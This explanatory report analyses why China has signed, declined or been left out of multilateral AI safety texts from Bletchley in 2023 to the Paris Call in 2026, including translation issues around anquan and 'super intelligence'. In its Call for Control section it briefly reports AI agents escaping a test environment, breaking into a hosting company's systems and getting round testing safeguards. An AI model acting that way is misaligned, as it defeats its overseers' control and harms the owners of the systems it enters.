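# Obstacles to China's participation in multilateral AI safety commitments

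## The kinds of AI safety commitment and what taking part means

A multilateral AI safety commitment is a text in which several governments, sometimes together with companies, state what they will do to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Governments have written a growing number of these since November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit. Most are not legally binding. China has signed some, declined others and had no chance to sign the rest. Its participation matters because Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, build advanced general-purpose models that people use well beyond China. A commitment that China hasn't joined does not cover those models or the Chinese state's own uses of AI.

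### The risks, and three kinds of commitment

Most of the texts deal with misuse, loss of control or military accidents. Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a chemical or biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system does something its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Concern about this has grown with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Military accidents have their own meetings and texts. The fear is that a weapon or warning system misidentifies what it detects, or that one side mistakes the other's malfunction for an attack, and that fighting starts before anyone has checked.

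Washington and Beijing describe the civilian part of this list in similar words. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted talks with China to cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of preventing "abuse and misuse" and of safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). So when China is absent from a text, disagreement about whether the dangers exist is probably a poor explanation. But statements at a press briefing are easy to make, and much depends on what a commitment requires of its signers.

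Some commitments are principles, which state an aim, such as that AI must stay under human control. Chinese President Xi Jinping has taken roughly that position, according to *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Governments can agree on a principle while meaning quite different things by it, and breaches are hard to detect.

A procedure is a step that somebody has to carry out, such as testing a model before release or reporting an incident. The Paris Call, a text on AI safety and security from 9 November 2026, consists largely of procedures. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers committed to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) are to include malicious use and loss of control.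 Carrying out a procedure leaves a record, such as a test report, and a missing record is easy to notice.

A limit is a commitment not to build something, or not to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a proposed limit in domestic law, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban the development of AI that surpasses humans, with penalties on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The best-known proposal for a limit between states is a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Limits are the hardest of the three kinds of commitment to accept, because a government that holds back loses out if a rival does not, and it will want some way to check what its rivals are doing.

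The same safety concern can be expressed as a principle, a procedure or a limit. "Humans must be able to switch AI off" is a principle. Requiring laboratories to test whether their models shut down on command is a procedure, and banning the release of models that fail the test is a limit. A report that China "supports" or "opposes" AI safety therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these was under discussion.

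### Treaties, declarations and company pledges

Commitments differ in legal form as well as content. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. A declaration is a political promise that governments endorse or sign (the terms are interchangeable here), and no court can enforce it. A company pledge is a promise by firms, with or without government backing. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), seventeen Chinese companies made such a pledge in December 2024 and proposed a system for testing models during development.

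These forms can mix. Heads of state and government from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, plus a few civil society groups, according to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Libnanews observed that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions.

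A government may hesitate to sign even a text that nobody can enforce, because signing can still have drawbacks. The clearest evidence of this comes from the United States. At a Paris summit in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Shine's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* reported that the United States refused to sign, and that Vice President JD Vance warned in a keynote speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Refusing can also win approval at home, but a government that thought the statement harmless would have had little reason to quarrel with its hosts over it.

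Signing a commitment can work against a government in several ways. Critics at home and abroad can quote the text back at a signer that ignores it. Negotiators tend to start from the previous text, so a vague sentence on testing may become a schedule of tests two years later. Signing also lends standing to whoever convened the meeting, which matters a good deal to a government that wants the rules written elsewhere. A declaration can also lead to new bodies. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the security of AI supply chains more than the safety of AI systems. The signers resolved to create working groups to put their aims into practice, as the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) shows. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that governments should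 avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026). He was worried about what such structures lead to, and that concern applies even if the first document isn't binding.

### Four ways of taking part only in part

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' participation on a five-step scale. Countries in the top tier are active across international mechanisms, standards, statements, evaluations and conferences, while those in the lowest tier meet none of the basic conditions. A separate set of indicators measures working cooperation, including whether the national computer emergency team belongs to an international network, whether the country has issued AI safety or security warnings jointly with foreign institutions since 2024, and whether it has joined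 multinational exercises with AI scenarios. Measuring this separately is sensible because a country can sign statements and attend conferences for years without sharing a warning. However, each indicator is recorded only as met or not met, so the score doesn't distinguish between a country that refused to take part and one that was never invited.

For the study of obstacles that difference is the whole point, and it helps to keep four situations apart.

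- A government signs, and then no follow-through is visible: no rule, test or report that an outsider can trace to the text. The word "visible" is important, since a ministry may act on a promise and publish nothing.
- A government attends and does not sign. The United States did this in Paris in February 2025. It had a say in the discussion and kept its name off the result.
- A government declines: it could have joined, and it stays away from the meeting or turns down the text.
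- A government receives no invitation, or does not qualify. All ten signers of the San Francisco Declaration belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains that dates from December 2025. China's absence from such a text is evidence about the hosts' intentions and says next to nothing about China's.

It is often impossible to tell from a list of signatories why a country is absent. The Paris Call, for instance, remains open to new signatories, so a country missing from it may have refused, may still be deciding, or may never have been approached by France. Only a record of invitations or a statement from one of the governments can show which is true.

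### Anquan: one word for safety and security

Another difficulty is that Chinese has a single ordinary word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English speakers usually separate safety, which concerns accidents and unintended harm, from security, which concerns attackers, though Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

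Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security can lead technical reviewers to miss risks. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), uses a rule of thumb from the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security about the harm its surroundings may do to the system. In his example, the makers of a self-driving car claim to have covered every hazard, but an attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and changes how the car perceives the road. This security failure defeats the safety claim. Zhao argues that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the list of hazards again and never ask for an analysis of attackers. He proposes using another word, *anbao* (安保), for security in new technical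 writing. He concedes that *anquan* is long established in the titles of Chinese laws and standards, and would not change those.

In politics, *anquan* also covers threats to the state. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, its translation of a draft national standard for generative AI services, the Georgetown University research centre CSET renders *anquan* as "cybersecurity" in the first half of the standard's title and as "safety" in the second. The translators note that the draft aims mainly to keep AI systems from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET found that an earlier Chinese standard, which named more than 30 safety risks, combined concerns that regulators anywhere would recognise, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, with guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system.

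The word is also very common in Chinese policy texts. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy language, counts 196 uses of *anquan* in its Chinese texts, against 371 of "artificial intelligence". It translates the word only as "safety", although *anquan* can also mean "security".

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time they translate *anquan*, and the choice affects what foreign readers think China has promised. In Xinhua's English account of Guo's September briefing, China puts "equal emphasis on development and security", wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and has just released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The usual Chinese phrases for all three contain *anquan*. English and Chinese names also differ for the body that China presents as its counterpart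 to the AI safety institutes, the state-backed organisations that test advanced models in Britain and elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives its English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association, while the Chinese name puts development before safety and calls the body a research network.

Because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", governments can sign a joint commitment that says "AI safety" in English and *anquan* in Chinese even if one has loss of control in mind and another also has political stability in mind. A translator who always writes "security" can also make a Chinese proposal on runaway AI look like a proposal on policing the internet. The shift from safety to security is not limited to China. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025)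 describes the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

### The US term "super intelligence"

The US government created another vocabulary problem in September 2026. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as what US law already calls artificial intelligence, until the government adopts a new definition. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions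 for objectives set by people, which would seem to include ordinary spam filters.

Researchers had been using "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean still-hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at every conceivable task. Both senses are now in use. American officials who propose talks on "SI safety" mean AI safety in general, whereas the Sanders bill uses the researchers' sense and would not cover simpler AI such as spam filters.

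Beijing has responded politely to the American change of term but still says "artificial intelligence". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo said China respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). When the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue that month, Washington named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Guo called it an artificial intelligence dialogue. Some American partners have not fully adopted the term either. A footnote in the San Francisco Declaration records that for some participants "SI" means "AI".

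News reports can also introduce the new term when they paraphrase officials. After that declaration, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning criticised groupings that shut countries out. The US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026) paraphrased her as saying that SI should benefit all humanity, while *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes her from the same briefing as saying "artificial intelligence is a shared asset of humanity".

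### Three grades of evidence for an obstacle

There are three kinds of evidence about why China stayed out of a text, or signed one and did little, and they differ in how close they are to the decision.

The closest evidence is a reason stated by Chinese officials, such as Mao's objection to exclusive groupings. A named official gave that reason on the record, and other governments can hold Beijing to it. It is good evidence of China's position but weaker evidence of motive, since foreign ministries everywhere pick the reasons that sound best. A stated reason is stronger evidence when China acts on it consistently, especially when that is inconvenient.

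The next kind of reason is one reported by participants, meaning people who took part in the talks or were briefed on them. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in November 2026 that the two countries' planned mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational. According to people briefed on the preparations, it reported, communication still ran largely through direct contact between senior officials. Such accounts can reveal things no spokesperson will confirm, but they are partial, often anonymous, and influenced by the source's interests. After meeting Xi, Trump wrote that the Chinese leader "seemed to like" the name super intelligence. The Straits Times noted that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this.

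The most indirect evidence is an outsider's inference, in which an analyst works back from documents or behaviour to a motive. Most writing on China and AI safety is of this kind, and competent people reach opposite conclusions from the same material. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read the Chinese companies' pledge of December 2024 as a sign of "surprising consensus" with American developers about safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project read the same pledge alongside official standards that ten of the seventeen signatories had helped to draft. Those standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed monthly, and list violations of "core socialist values" first among the risks. Colville concluded that the pledge puts political security first. His evidence is strong on what a Chinese model must pass before launch but weaker on what else the companies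 test for, and he acknowledges that they have their own internal safety benchmarks.

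## Which texts China has signed, declined or been left out of

Governments issued seven prominent civilian texts on AI safety between November 2023 and November 2026. China signed three and the United States signed four. The only two that both countries signed are the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026. In the table, "not listed" means only that a government's name is missing from the list of signatories. In most of these cases, the public record doesn't show whether anyone asked China to sign.

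| Text | Date | Legal force | Main content | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Non-binding | Shared view of the risks from the most capable models; joint research | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Non-binding | Cooperation between public bodies that study AI safety; democratic values | Not listed; no invitation established | Signed |
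| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Non-binding | Shared risk thresholds; compatible safety tests | Not listed; no reason published | Signed |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | Non-binding | Inclusive and sustainable AI; coordinated governance | Signed | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | Non-binding | Wider access to AI; voluntary principles on trust and cooperation | Signed, by press reports | Signed, by press reports |
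| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | Non-binding | Mandatory testing; incident reports; a possible UN-based institution | Not listed; no reason published | Not listed |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Non-binding | Common evaluation framework; shutdown mechanisms; alert systems | Not listed; no invitation established | Joined the talks, did not sign |

### Bletchley and Seoul compared

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to work out next steps for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summit's declaration came on the first day. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States. New Zealand added its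 name almost a year later.

The declaration's signers accepted that frontier models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made modest commitments to identify risks together, build up the science and write domestic policies, which they acknowledged might differ with national circumstances and laws. They encouraged companies to be open about dangerous capabilities but did not require any particular test. The declaration also discusses helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, a theme Beijing likes. It mentions human rights twice, so such wording did not by itself stop China from signing.

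On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with AI companies that government agencies would test next-generation models before and after release, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had signed the summit's declaration but was not part of this agreement, the summit's one practical arrangement. Pinsent Masons named no Chinese developer among the companies involved.

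The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. The leaders' text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), came from the same ten countries and the EU as the testing arrangement. Its annex on the science of AI safety, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), refers back to the Bletchley session on testing. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU set out a longer programme a day later in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China is not listed in either the leaders' or the ministers' text, although a Chinese firm was among the 16 companies that made safety pledges at the summit.

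The Seoul texts differed from the Bletchley Declaration in two ways. First, the copy published by the UK Government shows that the leaders called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that is not in the Bletchley Declaration and that a one-party state could have trouble signing. Second, the ministers moved towards measuring risk. Governments that signed their statement agreed to help decide how much risk is too much, whereas at Bletchley they had agreed only that there was a risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the ministers wanted red lines for AI risk and interoperable guidelines for safety testing, meaning guidelines similar enough for one country to understand another's results. Their possible criteria for judging a model included its capabilities, its safeguards, how well those safeguards withstand attack, and the larger system a company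 builds it into. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, governments hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France.

The host had changed too, though perhaps less than the move to Seoul suggests, since the Seoul texts first appeared on the British government's website. No drafting history is public for either summit, so it is unknown whether Chinese officials saw the Seoul drafts, asked for changes or lost an argument over them.

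The simplest explanation for China's absence from the leaders' text is that the hosts built on an existing group that didn't include China. This is an inference from two identical membership lists, and nothing published rules out that China turned down a place in the testing arrangement in 2023. But the narrowing to a smaller group began at Bletchley, one day after China signed there, so it can't have been a response to anything Beijing did about Seoul.

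China's absence from the ministers' text is harder to explain. China, Brazil and Ireland are on the Bletchley list but not on this one, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The signatories were not limited to Western allies, since India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed. Ireland's absence is a reason not to assume that missing countries objected to the text. The EU, of which Ireland is a member, signed, and it seems unlikely that Ireland objected to safety testing. A country may be missing for other reasons, such as its minister not attending the meeting.

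Another Australian Government page gives attendance as Australia, 27 other countries and the EU. That makes 28 countries, one more than signed the ministers' statement, and the page does not name the extra one. If it was China, then China attended and chose not to sign. If it was Brazil or Ireland, China may have stayed away or not been invited. The official lists alone do not show which of these happened, and Beijing published no reason for not signing.

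### Seoul and Paris compared

China signed again nine months later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, with China tenth. The copy distributed by the newswire CNW (2025) adds the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. Bloomberg's Katz (2025) gave the same total in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*. TRT Global's *61 pays s'engagent pour une IA "ouverte", "inclusive" et "éthique* gives 61 countries. Press reports about these texts often differ slightly in this way, but the differences seldom affect China's status.

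This time China signed and the United States did not, the reverse of what the two largest AI powers had done in Seoul. Britain also declined. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain had been unable to agree to all parts of the declaration and joined only initiatives that served its national interest, according to TRT Global. He also said he didn't know why Washington had refused. The closest the United States came to giving a reason was Vice President Vance's speech against heavy regulation. When it signed, China gave no comparable explanation of why it accepted the Paris text but not the Seoul one.

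The summits' focus had changed as well as China's position. The Seoul ministers had worked on thresholds and tests. The Paris signers wanted AI to be open, inclusive and ethical, hoped to keep the market from concentrating in a few firms, and gave much attention to sustainability. The summit also set up an observatory, run by the International Energy Agency, to track how much energy AI uses. The Paris text mentioned safety mainly as one of several qualities AI should have, and Katz quotes a priority that AI be "safe, secure and trustworthy" among other things. Governments could sign it without opening any models to outside testers.

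France and India co-hosted the summit; the previous two were held in Britain and South Korea. India's role made developing countries' concerns more likely to shape the agenda, and China usually presents itself as a champion of those concerns. As with Seoul, there is no public record of who proposed which sentence in the text.

The Paris text had roughly twice as many signers as the Seoul ministers' text. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul, all signed at Paris. Six of the 27 Seoul countries did not: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States. Because Brazil and Ireland followed the same path as China, China's absence from Seoul is harder to attribute to a specifically Chinese objection. The other two may have been absent for quite different reasons, but their return suggests that Paris was easier to join, either because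 the invitations went out more widely or because the text demanded less.

China may sign principles and avoid procedures, it may sign what it is invited to sign, or it may prefer texts on which developing countries have had some influence. The two comparisons fit all three explanations. Three summits aren't enough to tell them apart, because content, host and membership changed together each time. A better test would be a text with demanding procedures that was also open to everyone and friendly to the United Nations. The closest example appeared in September 2026, after one more summit of the older kind.

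### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 continued in the direction set in Paris. Its declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called *chakras*, and consists of voluntary principles on how countries should develop and share AI, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The pillars include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science and training. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* records that signers also stressed respect for national sovereignty. This language suited Beijing and, by 2026, Washington as well.

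Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also lists the EU and Britain as endorsers. The Indian state broadcaster, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), put the total at 88 countries and international organisations, while Vikaspedia gives 91, probably because some joined late.

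The United States had refused the Paris statement a year earlier, so its endorsement of the New Delhi text is some evidence that the text was undemanding. Fortune's reporter found that the week brought a lot of investment but few binding commitments. China's endorsement confirms that it is willing to join a broad group of signatories that includes its main rival. It is little evidence of whether China would accept outside testing, because nobody in New Delhi was asking for that.

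### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. That summer, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, a leading American developer, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several heads of AI companies had since called for slower development. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), opens with such incidents, in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real networks.

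It contains three requests, each to a different audience.

- The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and qualified evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see to it that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
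- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". Such a body would set standards, enable verification (checks on whether parties keep their commitments) and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" in the first request is odd, because the request is addressed to companies and only a government can make a test compulsory. The text sets no deadline for doing so. As Hindustan Times pointed out, the Call creates no agency, thresholds or global testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of these. A signer in September 2026 therefore endorsed a policy direction, though a much more definite one than at Paris or New Delhi.

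The third request would be the most consequential for any country that builds frontier models. Suppose member states agreed on a threshold for cyberattack capability and a laboratory's new model crossed it. States would then meet and need to know whether the laboratory's account of the model was true. Someone would have to carry out an inspection, or at least see test results that the company might prefer to keep private. The Call does not specify who would do this.

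Twenty-two leaders signed on the first day, 21 from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Many were European, but the leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* made the group look more Western than it was by describing Singapore as the only Asian country involved, though the newspaper's own list includes Kazakhstan and two Gulf states.

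Neither China nor the United States is on the list, though the American position was public. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He didn't name the Call, but the possible UN-based institution it raises is close to what he was rejecting.

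China gave no public reason. In some respects the Call is close to what Chinese officials say they want. It involves the United Nations, it does not mention democratic values, and its signers promise not to widen the gap in AI access between countries. Six days before the launch, Guo Jiakun told reporters that China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua. But he was answering a question about American technology executives and did not mention the Nordic initiative, which may not have reached Beijing by then.

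In early July 2026, foreign minister Wang Yi visited Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway, and the four countries agreed with China to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026). Finland and Norway were therefore in contact with China about AI governance less than three months before the launch. They may have shown China a draft, but this cannot be established. Chinese officials were also holding talks with the United States the week of the launch. Senior representatives of the two countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, and a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping was planned for the 24th. China may have preferred not to commit itself before that meeting, but this is a guess based on the timing.

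Two features of the Call could plausibly have put China off, access for independent evaluators and verification by an international body, because both would let outsiders look closely at Chinese models. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from the text itself and not from anything a Chinese official has said, and many other governments were also missing. Britain and France were not on the first list either, though both later took part in the Paris Call, whose signers cite the Call for Control with approval. Sweden was also absent, although it had joined the July talks with Wang Yi. The Call for Control remains open for endorsement, so China can still join it.

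### The Paris Call

France turned several of these ideas into more detailed commitments on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads, researchers and officials, many by video, and the meeting ended with a signed text. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Apart from the host and city, it is unrelated to the Paris statement that China signed in February 2025.

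The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Governments, researchers and developers would use shared technical standards and testing tools, with special attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They agree to publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The repository could hold, for example, stress test results or protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The standard format is meant to make findings comparable, because two laboratories can now both report that a model is safe after running quite different tests.

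Under the second commitment, developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and which risks are known, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A company could use that phrase to put off evaluation for a long time. Developers make a firmer promise to build in ways of stopping a model's operations, which applies during training and internal use as well as after release. It covers only operations "within their control". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it, and can't shut down other people's copies. The signers acknowledge the related danger that users will remove the safeguards from such a model, and say they want to address it while preserving the benefits of open release.

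The third commitment concerns warnings. Signers want rapid alert systems for serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents, and they aim to classify the severity of incidents in the same way across countries. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The Paris Call is weaker than the Call for Control on institutions, because its signers will only explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and have no plan for a UN body.

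Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked means of enforcement, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he did not object to anything in the statement, but that voluntary standards without regulators to follow them up had failed before.

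China is on neither official list of signatories, although the two lists differ. The Dutch government names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office named only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as relayed in the Turkish report *Kanada, Fransa, Norveç, Microsoft ve OpenAI yapay zeka güvenliği bildirisini imzaladı*. Most newspapers followed the shorter list. The three extra countries may have signed late, since the Canadians said that the list would be updated. Alternatively, a Dutch official may have copied the attendance list, since the nine countries are the host and the eight whose leaders took part, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The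 lists of companies also differ by one name, the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

The United States is on neither list either, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, so the US government heard the case and did not sign. The French presidency did not name China among the participants. France published no list of invitations and China published no comment on the text, so it cannot be established whether China declined to attend or was not invited. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) shows that Mao Ning's objection to exclusive groupings came a week later and concerned the San Francisco Declaration, so it does not explain China's absence from Paris.

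According to ABC Color, the Paris Call meeting continued contacts between politicians and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. China is not a member of the G7. In the preamble, the signers credit the G7's Hiroshima process, the company pledges from Seoul, the Évian meeting, a UN Security Council session on AI and the Call for Control. They do not mention the Bletchley Declaration, the 2025 Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration, the three texts that China signed. The omission is probably unintentional, since the preamble concentrates on frontier risks and companies. But a Chinese diplomat could read the preamble as a history of AI safety in which China's government had little part outside the Security Council.

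The terms of the Paris Call would not obviously have excluded China. They require developers to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and Chinese regulators already set such standards for models in China. China could point to that clause if it wanted to sign. It would have more trouble with the provisions on publishing evaluation results and on channels for whistleblowers, depending on how much it treated as sensitive. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments would be without the two countries that lead in AI. Google and Meta had not signed either, so the Call also did not cover some important American models.

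China signed France's text in February 2025 but was absent from the one in November 2026. For the first, France and India held an open summit with participants from more than 100 countries and asked them to agree to broad principles. For the second, Macron gathered a selected group and asked for agreement to procedures. China's signatures in February 2025 and at Bletchley count against the idea that it simply avoids texts from Western hosts. Comparing the two French texts doesn't show whether the selection of participants or the procedures made the difference.

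### Texts and bodies with restricted membership

Some AI safety work takes place in bodies that China cannot join just by signing a document. The clearest example is the Hiroshima process, which the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, with the EU also taking part) began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. China had no seat when the members wrote these. Japan later set up a Friends Group for supportive governments outside the G7, which accept principles that others have already settled. China was not among the group's first members, and it cannot be established whether Japan ever approached Beijing about it.

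Unlike the declarations, the Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. According to its secretary general, Alain Berset, the convention covers AI systems throughout their life and deals with risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its scope is broader than frontier safety in some ways but narrower in others, since its drafters were not mainly concerned with risks such as bioweapons.

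The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records 13 signatories by February 2025, including the United States, Israel, Canada and Japan, so non-European states can join. But those four had all taken part in the negotiations, and China had not. A non-European state that did not take part can accede only once the convention is in force, and then only if the Council invites it with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Any single party could therefore block China's accession. There is no public sign that China has sought an invitation or that anyone has proposed one, and given the convention's subject, it is doubtful that either side would be keen.

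The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science matters more for day-to-day safety work. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, building on cooperation that leaders had endorsed in the Seoul annex. China was not a founding member. The founding members came mostly from the countries behind the Seoul leaders' text, plus Kenya. No public record establishes that the members invited China, or that China asked to join and was refused.

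China's absence from the network could make later texts harder for it to accept. Signers of the Paris Call recognise the network's role in making evaluation methods and results comparable. If the network's members agree on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, a common framework may well use their method. If China then signed the Paris Call, it would be working with tests that other governments had designed, and it would find them easier to adopt than to change. This gives China a practical reason to hesitate, separate from the wording of any declaration.

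Some governments also hold selective meetings before the texts appear. On 18 September 2026, three days before the Call for Control, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened what an official statement called "like-minded ministers" to discuss AI safety, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Canada went on to sign both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. The statement does not connect the meeting with either text, and governments routinely consult friendly governments first. Still, much of the debate over a declaration may be finished before it opens to all countries.

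The United States reportedly planned to write to the countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement, warning them against joining initiatives whose requirements it considered incompatible with its own. Responding to these reports in August 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that every country had the right to choose its partners and that China opposed "bloc confrontation" on AI, according to Anews' *China says nations free to choose AI models* (2026). A month earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up an AI organisation that China promotes and will host.

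## China's case for the United Nations and its own AI organisation

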